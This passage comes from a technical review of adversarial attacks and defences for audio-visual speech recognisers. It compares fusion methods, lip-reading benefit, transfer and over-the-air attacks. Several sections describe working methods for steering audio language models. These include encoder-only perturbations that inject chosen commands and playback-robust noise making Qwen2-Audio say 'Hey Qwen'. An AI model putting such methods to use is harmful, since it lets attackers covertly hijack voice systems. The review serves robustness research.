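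Lip reading has improved unevenly. Increasing Auto-AVSR's training data from 1,759 to 3,448 hours cut its lip-reading WER from 31.1% to 19.1% on TED talks, but only from 113.2% to 110.1% on video calls. *The Lipreading Gap* reports that the best published WER on LRS3 is below 17%. Using a language model as the decoder doesn't remove the difficulty, since the lip reader in *SLAM-LLM* (2026) reached 28.3%, almost the same as AV-HuBERT.

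Lip reading is a more plausible fallback for a fixed set of commands. *NAVIR* (2026) lists results for models trained on GRID itself, and the best model had a WER of 1.83% on speakers from the training data and 10.21% on new speakers. A model could still confuse b with p at a WER of 1.83%, because only one of the six words in each command is a letter.

A system could also switch to lip reading alone when it detects an attack, but false alarms would increase errors on clean speech. Auto-AVSR has a word error rate (WER) of 0.9% on clean TED talks when it uses both audio and video. If a detector wrongly sent 5% of clean recordings to the lip reader, the average WER would double to about 1.8%, assuming those recordings were no harder than the rest.

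A less drastic rule would use the video to identify the viseme, a group of speech sounds that look alike on the lips, and the audio to pick a sound within that group. An attacker who changed only the audio could then only cause confusion between sounds in the same group. But the rule needs a lip-reading model that rarely gets the viseme wrong. In *The Lipreading Gap*, the best model matched 82% of visemes in isolated words, AV-HuBERT matched 71%, and people matched 53%. Context would probably help in full sentences, but the rule would still add many errors to transcripts of clean speech.

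The camera angle matters too. Jain and Harte tested AV-HuBERT on commands filmed from the front and from the side. In the side view, its WER from lips alone rose from 87.1% to 102.5%, but its WER from lips and sound together rose only from 33.1% to 34.2%, about the same as from sound alone (34.0%). A test on unaltered sound would therefore barely show that the lip video had stopped providing any protection.

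### Fusion methods that limit one stream

Two models can be equally accurate on clean input but differ greatly in robustness when one stream is altered. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) demonstrates this with a linear model, where the correct output depends on some information found only in the first source, some found only in the second, and some found in both. In speech, whether a consonant is voiced can mostly only be heard, while a closure of the lips can be both heard and seen. A model can take the shared information from either source, or some from each, and make the same predictions on clean input, so training on clean input does not favor taking it from the lips.

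Kim and Ghosh proposed training on the worst case over the sources:

MaxSSN loss = max over i of (loss when only source i is noisy)

They solved this exactly for their linear model. Let a, b and s be the squared sizes of the true weights on the sound-only, lip-only and shared information. If a is at least b + s, the best model takes all the shared information from the lips and uses the sound only for what the lips don't show. This is much the same as identifying the viseme from the lips alone.

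For example, with a = 5, b = 0 and s = 3, noise in the sound causes a squared error of 8σ² if the shared information comes from the sound, 5.75σ² if it comes equally from both, and 5σ² if it comes from the lips. The model can't remove the remaining 5σ² without giving up information that only the sound contains, such as the difference between "pat" and "bat". The solution also assumes that the lips show the shared information as precisely as the sound does, which is far from true of current lip readers.

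Kim and Ghosh also analysed attacks on a linear classifier. Adversarial training usually perturbs all the inputs at once. In their analysis, this doesn't determine which source the model uses for the information they share, so it may leave the model dependent on the sound. Training against attacks on one source at a time works better when one source has much more influence of its own than the other, as is probably the case in speech recognition.

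Kim and Ghosh tested random noise and missing data, but not attacks, in a system that detects cars with a camera and a laser scanner. When the noise was in whichever source reduced accuracy more, training on the MaxSSN loss raised average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 47.4% to 71.7% on easy cases. On clean data, the same training barely changed average precision for easy cases but lowered it from 72.7% to 67.1% for moderately hard ones. A fusion layer that learns which features to mix raised average precision on the noisy easy cases from 47.4% to 62.0% without training on noise.

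Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a network to identify which of several streams is inconsistent with the others, a task called odd-one-out learning. With three streams, their model combines features in four ways, once from all three streams and once from each pair. The odd-one-out network estimates how likely each stream is to have been altered, and the model weights the four combinations accordingly. Training uses attacks on the complete model, including the defence, but leaves the feature extractors unchanged.

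With an attack on the sound, this model identified 46.5% of verbs correctly, compared with 0.1% for ordinary concatenation. A model that never received the sound scored 53.9%. The fusion layer from Kim and Ghosh, trained on attacked examples, scored 20.4%. Accuracy on clean clips did not fall, even though the odd-one-out network recognised only 67% of them as unaltered.

These results may overstate how well the defence works. Each attack took only ten gradient steps, whereas Olivier and Raj used 200 for their untargeted attacks on Whisper, and it altered the spectrogram directly rather than the waveform. The tests also always used three streams, so two unaltered streams could outvote the altered one. With only sound and lips, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. A designer who expects attacks only on the sound could trust the lips and ignore the sound, but the system would then have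 the lip-reading error rates in the table above.

Yang, Wei and colleagues studied models with two input streams, which is closer to the case of speech. They argue that when a model relies more on one stream, as speech recognisers do on sound, the other stream ends up with a small margin and the dominant one with a large weight. Under their robustness bound, both effects make the dominant stream easier to attack. Their method first trains the model to enlarge the smaller margin, then adjusts the weights to raise the bound.

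They tested it on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of videos of actions that make a sound. The table gives the percentage of actions recognised correctly.

| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 11.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 36.9 | 26.2 |
| Larger margins and adjusted weights | 75.8 | 32.7 | 59.1 |
| Both methods | 76.2 | 46.4 | 62.6 |

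The ordinary model did worse with altered sound than with no sound, so the altered sound was overriding useful evidence in the video. Larger margins helped a lot, and the model with both methods more than quadrupled the accuracy under attack. Even so, its accuracy was 46.4% with the altered sound and would have been 62.6% if it had ignored the sound.

The gain nearly disappeared in a transformer that mixes sound and lip video throughout, where accuracy with attacked sound rose only from 22.8% to 23.7%. Yang, Wei and colleagues applied only the first step of their method there, because the mixing breaks the assumptions of their theory. This test also used a different collection of videos and different training, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to doubt that the method would work as well on recognisers that mix sound and lip video early.

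Training can also do less to enlarge the video margin for speech than for actions. A video of someone playing a guitar is usually enough to identify the action, but the lips don't show the difference between "pat" and "bat", so training can't do much to enlarge the margin between them.

### Methods tested on speech

None of the three fusion studies tested speech recognition. The closest work on defending against attacks comes from related tasks. *Push-Pull* (2022) concerns active speaker detection, which uses faces and sound to decide who in a video is talking. Adversarial training raised its mean average precision under three kinds of attack by 10 to 13 percentage points. The study also measured how much an attack changed the audio and video features after the model had let each influence the other. The same measurement in a speech recogniser, with only the sound attacked, would show how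 much the perturbation changes the lip features and give a rough estimate of k in the example. A survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), describes another audio-visual method that adds a curriculum (a planned order of training examples) to adversarial training.

For speech recognition itself, Ma and colleagues built a detector for their attacks on both audio and video, based on the idea that an attack weakens the correlation between the sound and the lip movements.

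The system in *Hearing Lips in Noise* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the lips to reconstruct clean audio features. It sorts clean speech into 40 clusters, roughly one for each English speech sound, and learns which clusters go with which lip shapes. For each video frame, it averages the cluster centres, weighted by how well each matches the lips. Because these features depend only on the video, an attack on the sound can't change them.

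In babble at −10 dB, this reconstruction reduced the WER on LRS3 from 72.6% to 37.5% for a model trained only on clean sound, but only from 28.4% to 26.8% for one trained with noise. It therefore helped most when the model had not been trained on that kind of corruption, which would usually be true of an adversarial perturbation as well. However, Hu and colleagues tested only noise. If the recogniser also receives the original sound, an attacker can still attack through it, and where two sounds look alike on the lips, the reconstructed features may be a guess.

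## What experiments with attacks on audio-visual models show

Researchers have successfully attacked audio-visual speech recognisers, but no published attack on these systems appears to alter only the audio. Most of the evidence on audio-only attacks therefore comes from other tasks, such as identifying the instrument in a video.

### Attacks on recognisers that read lips

Ma and colleagues attacked the sound and the lip video together. Their untargeted iterative attack cut word accuracy from 97.2% to 0.07% or less. Lip reading could hardly have helped here, because the attacker had altered the video too.

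The targeted attack is more informative. Ma and colleagues counted it as a success only if the model produced the attacker's exact transcript. It succeeded in 2% to 77% of cases, depending on how large a perturbation was allowed. Halving the limit on changes to the lip video lowered the success rate from 77% to 66% in one setting, from 36% to 19% in another and from 8% to 2% in a third. The proportional drop was largest in the third setting, where the attack succeeded least often.

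These results also suggest an upper limit for the missing case, a sound-only attack. An attacker who can't change the lips at all has fewer options than one who can change them a little, so with a perfect optimiser, a sound-only attack on this model would succeed at most 66%, 19% and 2% of the time in the three settings. These limits are approximate because real optimisers are imperfect.

The true lip movements may partly explain this result by keeping the transcript close to the true words, but the lip video also gives the attacker a second input to change. Even if the lip encoder had learned nothing useful about speech, an attacker could alter the transcript by changing the video, and a tighter limit on the pixel changes would weaken the attack. Separating the two explanations would require attacking the audio while leaving the video unchanged, and running the same attack on a matched audio-only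 recogniser. Ma and colleagues did neither. Carlini and Wagner attacked an audio-only recogniser, but their results can't serve as the comparison because they searched for the quietest perturbation that worked instead of fixing a limit.

The detector that Ma and colleagues built uses a separate network to score how well the sound and the lips are synchronised, and a low score suggests an attack. *DARE* (Mishra, Gupta and Gupta, 2021) later presented an attack on AVSR that fooled both the recogniser and a detector.

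### Naming instruments and actions

*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* comes closest to the missing experiment. Tian and Xu attacked the sound alone and included an audio-only model for comparison. Their networks receive six seconds of sound and one still frame, and assign a single label to the clip. They used three video datasets, which cover 11 musical instruments (MIT-MUSIC), 27 human actions such as chopping wood or tap dancing (Kinetics-Sounds), and 28 types of events (AVE).

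The table gives the percentage of clips that each model labelled correctly. The attacker could change each audio sample by up to 0.06, in either one large step or ten smaller ones.

| Collection | Attack on the sound | Sound only | Sound and video | Video only | Gain from adding video (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | None | 59.6 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 28.8 |
| Instruments | One step | 0.0 | 51.9 | 81.7 | 51.9 |
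| Instruments | Ten steps | 0.0 | 20.2 | 81.7 | 20.2 |
| Actions | None | 36.0 | 72.4 | 66.1 | 36.4 |
| Actions | One step | 1.9 | 36.4 | 66.1 | 34.5 |
| Actions | Ten steps | 0.1 | 11.2 | 66.1 | 11.1 |
| Events | None | 29.9 | 70.4 | 65.2 | 40.6 |
| Events | One step | 1.2 | 40.6 | 65.2 | 39.3 |
| Events | Ten steps | 0.0 | 15.2 | 65.2 | 15.2 |

The last column is the adversarial gain, measured in accuracy instead of WER. It is positive in every test, so adding video protected these models to some extent. But the gain depends heavily on the strength of the attack. On instruments, it was 51.9 points against the one-step attack, well above the gain without an attack, and only 20.2 points against the ten-step attack. The sound-only model got everything wrong under both attacks, so the difference comes entirely from how well each attack worked on the combined model. Testing with only a weak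 attack would therefore make the protection look much better than it is.

The combined models also did worse under attack than the video-only models. In another set of tests on instruments, iterative attacks on the sound cut the combined model's accuracy from 88.5% to 13.5%, or to 6.7% with a variant that adds momentum to the search. Using the video-only model instead would have given 81.7%. When Tian and Xu varied the size of the perturbations, the combined models did worse than the video-only ones only at larger sizes.

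These perturbations were probably much louder than the ones that fool Whisper. If the samples run from −1 to 1, as is common, a one-step perturbation of 0.06 gives an SNR of about 4 dB in a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, and is easy to hear. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether video would help against perturbations at an SNR of 35 or 40 dB.

### How the sound overrode the picture

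In the main version of the combined model, the sound cannot change what the picture contributes. The network extracts a feature vector f_a from the sound and f_v from the picture, places them side by side, and applies one layer of weights:

score for a label = w_a · f_a + w_v · f_v + b

This is the weighted sum from the "pat" and "cat" example, with the coupling k set to zero. We would expect it to produce the positive gains in the table, since the attacker has to overcome the evidence from the picture as well as from the sound. But nothing limits the size of the first term, so a strong enough attack can outweigh any picture, as it did in the averaged model for kitchen actions.

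Tian and Xu also tried four other ways of combining the features. Under the one-step attack on the sound, accuracy on instruments was 51.9% with concatenation and 35.6% when the model added the two vectors. It was lowest, at 28.9%, with FiLM, in which the sound features rescale the picture features, so an attack on one distorts both.

They concluded that more interaction between the streams may weaken robustness. The results for sound-only attacks only partly support this. Adding the vectors doesn't let the sound change the picture's contribution either, yet it did worse than a gated version of concatenation, which does let it (45.2%). The test set also had only 104 videos, so the gap between those two methods is ten videos.

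A network that they trained to find the source of a sound within an image gives clearer evidence of interaction between the two inputs. It compares features of the sound with those of each part of the image and gives more weight to the parts that match. In their examples, perturbing the sound made the network highlight the wrong part of an unaltered image. A speech recogniser that uses cross-attention could similarly give too little weight to useful lip features, though a speaker's mouth is much easier to locate because the software has already cropped the video around it.

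The defence has two parts. During training, an extra term in the loss makes the sound and picture features less similar, which is meant to produce tighter clusters within each stream. At test time, the model rebuilds each feature vector as a combination of a few vectors from clean training clips. Under the ten-step attack on the sound, the defence raised accuracy from 20.2% to 64.4% on instruments, from 11.2% to 44.7% on actions and from 15.2% to 53.0% on events. Accuracy without an attack barely changed. The defended models still did worse than the video-only ones.

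Another defence they tested, a training loss from earlier work on images, reached 79.8% accuracy on instruments under the same attack, mostly by making the model ignore the sound. Its accuracy on clean clips fell to 83.7%. That drop is tolerable when the picture alone identifies most instruments, but a speech recogniser that mostly ignored the sound would have the much higher error rates of lip reading.

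### Deciding who is speaking

Active speaker detection is closer to AVSR because it depends on how well the face's movements match the voice. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues attacked TalkNet, an active speaker detection network that uses cross-attention between audio and video. They chose 450 clips that TalkNet classified correctly, half of which showed the person speaking.

Attacking only the sound lowered mean average precision from 100% to 99%, attacking only the video lowered it to 77%, and attacking both lowered it to 65.2%. In a listening and viewing test, five volunteers could not reliably tell the altered clips from the originals.

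The model's almost complete resistance to a sound-only attack is encouraging for lip reading, but one reason for caution is that the attack could change the sound only very slightly. No audio sample could change by more than 0.0005, compared with 0.06 in the tests on instruments. If samples range from −1 to 1 and speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, the SNR would be at least 46 dB, making the added noise quieter relative to the speech than in most of the successful attacks on Whisper.

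Sound also has less influence in this task. A voice on the soundtrack doesn't reveal which of several people is speaking, so the model has to rely on the face. Chen and colleagues didn't test an audio-only model, which would be of limited use for this task anyway.

They suggest that attacks on the video worked better because a clip contains far more pixels than audio samples. The same is true of AVSR, where the cropped lip video has 193,600 pixels a second, about twelve times the number of audio samples. If this explanation is right, an attacker who can also alter the lip video has a large advantage over one who can alter only the audio, and the results of the attack by Ma and colleagues on both streams may overstate what an audio-only attack could do.

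Chen and colleagues also trained TalkNet to separate its features for speech and silence more clearly and to bring its sound and face features closer together. Under attacks on both streams, the best combination of these training terms raised mean average precision from 48–50% to more than 93%. Tian and Xu, however, had improved robustness by making the features of the two streams less similar. It is therefore unclear whether a speech recogniser should bring its sound and lip features together or keep them apart.

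### Questions about videos

Hussain and colleagues tested sound-only attacks on much larger models, which answer written questions about a video and its soundtrack. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2. They optimised one ten-second perturbation over many training clips, rather than a separate one for each clip, and repeated it to cover longer clips. They tried six objectives and a combination of all six.

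The table shows results for perturbations trained on AVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The last column gives the rise in WER when Hussain and colleagues added the same perturbations to LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed the altered recordings with the large Whisper model.

| What the perturbation was optimised to do | Success on AVQA (%) | Success on music questions (%) | SNR, ignoring overall volume (dB) | Rise in Whisper's WER (points) |
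|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six at once | 96.0 | 13.8 | −6.2 | 49.1 |
| Distort the sound encoder's output | 89.1 | 12.9 | −1.8 | 95.9 |
| Raise attention to sound | 56.2 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Lower attention to video | 18.7 | 7.9 | −1.0 | 10.0 |
| Randomise attention | 17.2 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Change the model's internal states | 15.1 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Lower the probability of the right answer | 10.3 | 10.7 | −11.5 | 97.2 |

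The attack with the 96% success rate used a perturbation with about four times the power of the original soundtrack, which probably masked much of the sound. None of the other perturbations was much quieter than the soundtrack. But loudness alone doesn't explain the results. The loudest perturbation had the lowest success rate on AVQA, and the ones near 0 dB ranged from 15% to 56%. All of them started from the same recording of bells, so the less successful ones give a rough idea of how much damage loud sound does by itself.

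The combined perturbation left the model with an accuracy of 3.9%, lower than random guessing should achieve on multiple-choice questions. The altered sound was therefore probably steering the model to wrong answers, not just depriving it of information, unless the model had stopped choosing from the options.

The success rate on music questions was low because a perturbation made for one kind of video transfers badly to another, so it is not good evidence that models resist such attacks. When Hussain and colleagues optimised a perturbation on the music collection, it succeeded on 89.1% of the music questions but only 2.3% of the AVQA questions.

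The evidence for other models is weaker. An attack designed to lower the probability of the right answer succeeded on only 5.1% of questions with Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.4% with Qwen 3 Omni, even when optimised on those models. But on VideoLLaMA2, much longer optimisation raised this attack's success rate from about 10% to 93%, so optimisation on the Qwen models may have stopped too early. In the version published in July 2026, Hussain and colleagues extended the study to four models, and the highest success rate was still 96%.

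Noise makes several speech recognisers rely more on video, but attacks on VideoLLaMA2 shifted its attention towards sound. Attacking the sound encoder raised attention to sound from 9.0 to 13.6 on the paper's scale and slightly lowered attention to video, although the attack's objective did not refer to attention. The perturbation that changed internal states had the same effect on attention to sound but succeeded only 15% of the time, so a shift towards sound is not enough to make an attack work.

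Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to how much a perturbation distorts the sound. Their results don't support this well. The distortion from the attacks on the sound encoder and on attention to video differed by less than 1 dB, yet one attack raised Whisper's WER by 96 points and the other by 10.

Audible speech can also mislead these models without any optimisation. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested models on videos in which a voice on the soundtrack speaks a false label. On questions about what the video shows, the voice lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 76.7% to 63.8%, and the model gave the false label 24.3% of the time. Qwen3-Omni-30B gave the false label 5.2% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only 0.15%. A capable model can evidently rely on the picture when the soundtrack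 contains a plainly spoken false label, but an optimised perturbation could still mislead it.

### Why transcription is a different problem

The most important difference between recognising instruments and recognising speech is how much useful information the video provides. For instruments, recognition was more accurate from the picture alone (81.7%) than from the sound alone (59.6%), but speech recognisers make far more errors from lips alone than from sound alone.

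In the weighted-sum example, the gain would be 6 dB if the video had the same weight as the sound and favoured the right answer as strongly, compared with 1.6 dB for the weaker lip evidence on "pat" and "cat". Tian and Xu therefore probably measured more protection than lip video would give a speech recogniser with the same kind of fusion.

Transcription may also be harder to attack than labelling a whole clip, because it requires many decisions instead of one. A six-second clip at the experiments' sampling rate contains 66,150 samples, and an attacker can use all of them to change one label. In the linear calculation, this makes the attack as effective as white noise 48 dB louder. A word that lasts a third of a second has about 5,300 samples at 16,000 a second, which reduces the figure to 37 dB. The attacker would have less influence over each word than over a clip's label, although one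 false word can make later errors easier to cause.

Timing could also help a speech recogniser. A false sentence may conflict with the lips at dozens of moments, whereas a still picture of a guitar conflicts with the label "flute" only once. A model that had learned to compare the words closely with the mouth's movements could use all of those conflicts. Active speaker detection uses timing too, but it only has to check that the mouth moves when the voice does, not distinguish a p from a t.

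Finally, a 90% success rate on questions about videos can't be converted into an error rate for transcripts. Changing one label or answer counts as a complete success for the attacker, but changing one word in a twenty-word sentence raises WER by only five percentage points.

### Adversarial training with both streams

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence for audio-visual models. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed a version of it for recognising actions in the Kinetics-Sounds dataset. They built eight models from different encoders and two fusion methods, and attacked both the audio and the video.

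Their attack searches for perturbations that maximise

L_label − λ₁ · L_time − λ₂ · L_match

The first term is the usual loss on the correct label. L_time measures how much the features vary over the clip, so keeping it low directs the attack at whatever stays constant in the video. L_match is the similarity between the sound and video features, which the attack also tries to lower. Zhang and colleagues added this term because, among the attacks they compared, the ones that transferred best to other models also left the sound and video features least alike.

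If the same pattern holds for the synchronisation detector for speech, an attack built to transfer between recognisers would be easier to detect, because it increases the mismatch between the sound and the lip movements. But an attacker with full access to both the recogniser and the detector could reverse the sign of the last term to keep the two consistent.

Adversarial training on video is slow because the attack has to process many frames for every training clip. Zhang and colleagues save time by dividing each clip into segments, computing one perturbation per segment from a sample of its frames, and applying it to the whole segment. They also vary the difficulty of training in cycles, hiding more of the input and switching off more of the fusion layer as each cycle goes on.

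The defended models were tested with white-box attacks. The three methods that used adversarial training outperformed the others by 10.9 percentage points. The new method beat the next best, the method of Yang, Wei and colleagues described earlier, by 2.28 points on average and by a similar margin on musical instruments. Both used adversarial training. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on attacked examples, and much less from how that training was adapted to two streams.

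Even the 2.28 points may overstate the new method's advantage, because that method trained on the same kind of attack that the researchers used in the test, while ordinary adversarial training used a standard one. A fairer comparison would include an attack that none of the models had seen.

It is also unclear how much of this would apply to sound-only attacks on speech recognisers. The action models relied mainly on video, and hiding part of the video hurt accuracy much more than hiding the same proportion of the sound. Speech recognisers rely mainly on sound, so the linear analysis by Kim and Ghosh favours training them against attacks on one stream at a time. For sound-only attacks, the training examples would combine altered sound with the original video of the lips.

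### The experiments side by side

The perturbation sizes below are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by loudness. A "per sample" limit is the most the attacker could change any one value in the waveform.

| Study | Task | Stream attacked | Perturbation size | Audio-only model under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Speech recognition | Sound and lips together | Separate limits for sound and lips, with the lip limit halved in some tests | None |
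| Tian and Xu | Naming instruments, actions and events | Sound, video, or both | Up to 0.06 per sample in the comparison with audio-only models | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Deciding who is speaking | Sound, video, or both | Up to 0.0005 per sample | None |
| Hussain and colleagues | Answering questions about videos | Sound | SNR of −11.5 to 0.6 dB | None, although they tried the perturbations on Whisper |
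| Zhang and colleagues | Recognising actions and instruments | Sound and video together | Separate limits for sound and video | None |

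## Attackers who ignore the video or play the sound through the air

An attacker who optimises the sound against the complete audio-visual model can find perturbations that weaken the evidence from both the lips and the sound. Many attackers couldn't do this, because some would have only an audio-only recogniser to work with and others would have to play the sound in a room without knowing what the speaker will say. Both restrictions make the perturbation's effect on the lip evidence more like that of ordinary noise, so lip reading might keep more of the benefit it gives against noise.

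No published experiment appears to have tested either kind of attack on an audio-visual recogniser. The evidence comes from audio-only models, so applying it to audio-visual ones is an inference.

### Replaying a perturbation made for another model

A perturbation transfers if it also causes errors in a model that the attacker did not optimise it against. In the linear calculation, the attacker points the perturbation against the weights of the source model, so its effect on a second model depends on the angle between the two sets of weights. If the cosine of that angle is 0.1 and the weights are equally large overall, the perturbation moves the second model's score a tenth as far as the source model's, a loss of 20 dB. For one second of sound, it is still as effective as white noise 22 dB louder.

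In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.65 on sound, changing "pat" to "cat" takes a shift of 8 without video and 9.6 with it. Suppose a perturbation shifts the evidence by 12 in the source model. If 60% of that shift carries over to the target model, it is 7.2 and the attack fails with or without video. At 70% it is 8.4, and the attack succeeds without video but fails with it. At 90% it is 10.8, and the attack succeeds either way. A failed replay is therefore poor evidence that lip reading helped, because the perturbation might also have failed without video.

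### Transfer between audio-only recognisers

How much carries over depends heavily on how similar the recognisers are.

| Perturbation made on | Replayed to | WER without attack (%) | WER under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 2 | 9–19 |
| HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 2 | 4–12 |
| Four public models | Their fine-tuned versions | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Whisper small | Whisper large | – | 53.0 |
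| Whisper small | Wav2Vec 2.0 | – | 42.1 |
| Whisper small | HuBERT | – | 39.8 |

The first two rows come from Xie and colleagues, who altered only three seconds of each recording. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT both process the raw waveform and transcribe it frame by frame, and perturbations made on Wav2Vec 2.0 were about half as effective on HuBERT. The same kind of attack barely affected Whisper. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's spectrogram input, its supervised training on a huge amount of transcribed speech, and its decoder, which can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound.

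Whisper resists these perturbations without any video, so if someone replayed them to *Whisper-Flamingo* and they failed, that wouldn't show that the lips had protected it. Hussain and colleagues also found that perturbations rarely transferred between the larger audio-visual models they attacked.

Attacks transfer much better when the target model was fine-tuned from the source model. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, fine-tuned four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They attacked the fine-tuned models with perturbations made on the public originals, at an SNR of at least 27 dB. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. More fine-tuning barely helped. After 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the WER under attack was still about 82%, only 4 to 5 points lower than after 30 hours.

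This matters for AVSR because many systems, including *M2S-AVSR* and *Whisper-Flamingo*, build on public audio models such as Whisper. *Whisper-Flamingo* fine-tuned Whisper on the sound from its videos, then froze it and added the lip-reading layers. A perturbation made to fool the public Whisper would probably distort the audio features in such systems almost as badly as in Whisper. AV-HuBERT learned its audio and video features together, so perturbations made on Whisper might fail against it for reasons unrelated to lip reading.

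An attacker may not need the whole source model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025), a single perturbation optimised on the audio encoder made an audio language model produce a chosen command in an average of 73% to 93% of tests, depending on the command, while random noise never did. Llama-AVSR also passes the output of a ready-made audio encoder to a language model, but it adds lip tokens that could contradict the false command.

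Training can considerably reduce the transfer of attacks to audio-only models. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned models on perturbations made partly on the original public models, and penalised changes in the internal features. This cut the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, but raised the WER without an attack from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who trained a substitute model with the same defence could still raise the WER to between 37% and 49% in Polish and Portuguese. Lip video might add to this protection, but comparing a defended audio-visual model with an undefended audio-only one would not separate the effect of the video from that of the training.

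### A more transferable attack

The last three rows of the table come from Liao and colleagues, whose attack resynthesises the recording. One network converts the speech into features, the attacker changes the features by at most 10% of their overall size, and a second network, the vocoder, converts them back into sound. The attacker chooses changes that make the correct transcript improbable for the small Whisper model, with a penalty for unnatural-sounding audio. Changing speech features rather than individual audio samples is meant to exploit weaknesses that many recognisers share.

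The attack raised the small Whisper model's WER to 75%, and more than half of that effect carried over to the Wav2Vec and HuBERT models. On average, the transferred attacks produced a WER 26.6 points higher than the strongest older attack. Different audio encoders therefore hinder attackers less than the results from Xie and colleagues suggest.

People could also still understand the altered speech. Ten volunteers transcribed it with a WER of 5.5% and judged 86% of the recordings indistinguishable from the originals. An audio-visual model would probably also treat such speech as clean, so it would not give the lips the extra weight it gives them in loud noise.

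### Removing the video from the same model

Researchers could separate the effect of the lip video from that of the audio encoder by replaying the perturbation to one audio-visual model twice, once with the video and once without. Both tests use the same audio encoder, so it can't explain a difference between the results.

A model may make more errors without video even when nobody is attacking it, so each test needs its own baseline:

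benefit of lips = rise in WER without video − rise in WER with video

Suppose a model has a WER of 1% with video and 4% without it, and a replayed perturbation raises these to 12% and 15%. Both rise by 11 points, so the video gave no extra protection against the attack. If the WER without video had instead risen by 46 points, to 50%, the video would have prevented 35 points of that increase.

Without a model trained only on audio as a baseline, an experimenter could mistake an audiovisual model's weakness on sound alone for a benefit of lip reading. Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, trained the same recurrent network with and without video and tested both versions on sound alone at an SNR of 0 dB. The WER was 51.5% for the version trained with video and 46.4% for the audio-only version. Hiding the video in some training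 examples reduced the gap but did not close it.

Newer architectures have less of this problem. Chang and colleagues found that conformers, which combine attention with convolution, could cope with missing video if their training included examples of it. The model in *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) never did worse than its audio-only equivalent, however many video frames were missing.

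*Whisper-Flamingo* would be especially convenient for this test, because removing its lip-reading layers leaves exactly the fine-tuned audio-only Whisper. In babble at 0 dB, adding the layers to the medium-sized model cut the WER from 12.6% to 7.0%, a noise gain of 5.6 points. An experimenter could optimise a perturbation against the audio-only model and replay it to the full one. Both use the same audio encoder, so any reduction in errors would come from the added layers and the video. A second perturbation, optimised against the full model, would show how much of that protection remains when the attacker accounts for the video.

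### Playing the sound in a room

When an attacker plays the sound aloud instead of editing a file, the loudspeaker, room echo, microphone and background noise all change the perturbation before it reaches the recogniser. Qin and colleagues took early steps towards solving this by optimising perturbations to work after random simulated room echoes. In general, the attacker minimises the average loss over many possible distortions, so the perturbation can't depend on details that only one room preserves.

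Making a perturbation survive playback usually makes it louder. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically hear attacks that survive playback. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, tested three earlier attacks with simulated room echo and measured SNRs of 8.5 to 22 dB when a perturbation had to alter one command, and 8.4 to 18 dB when the same perturbation had to alter five. File-based attacks on Whisper worked with quieter perturbations, at about 35 to 45 dB, although the recogniser was different and the attacker could tailor each perturbation to one recording.

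Even these louder perturbations may not make a model rely more on the lips. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that babble at 10 dB hardly changed how the recognisers they measured weighted sound and video. If the weighting depends on loudness, an attack at 15 dB could be loud enough for people to notice but too quiet to change it.

Some room attacks are much louder. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Their targeted perturbations contained no speech but made the model output phrases such as "Hey Qwen". As files, they worked every time. When the researchers played them on a laptop and recorded them with a phone, the success rate depended on which distortions they had included in the optimisation:

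| Distortions included in the optimisation | Success after playback (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Shifts in time | 0 |
| Shifts in time and added noise | 0 |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70 |
| All three | 100 |

Each figure comes from only ten outputs, so the difference between 70% and 100% is three outputs and is less convincing than the difference between 0% and 100%.

The re-recorded perturbation was also fragile. Full-strength noise reduction cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, but noise reduction at 75% strength or less had no effect. Changing the sample rate by 20% or compressing and decompressing the sound with a neural codec also stopped it. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such processing can account for it when optimising the perturbation. Lip reading might make these defences more practical by correcting errors they introduce, but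 this would need testing.

Video of the speaker's lips would give a recogniser another cue for rejecting these phrases, because they can be played while nobody's mouth is moving. The recogniser would have to learn to output nothing then, and ordinary training on clips of people talking may not teach it that.

Sadasivan and colleagues also made perturbations to play over someone's speech, designed to push the audio encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean sound. When they added these to audio files, changing each sample by at most 0.1, the transcripts differed from those of clean speech by 55% of words on average, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, this limit allows a perturbation as loud as the speech, an SNR of 0 dB. Lip video prevents many errors in noise at that level, so it should at least reduce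 the errors that random noise would also cause.

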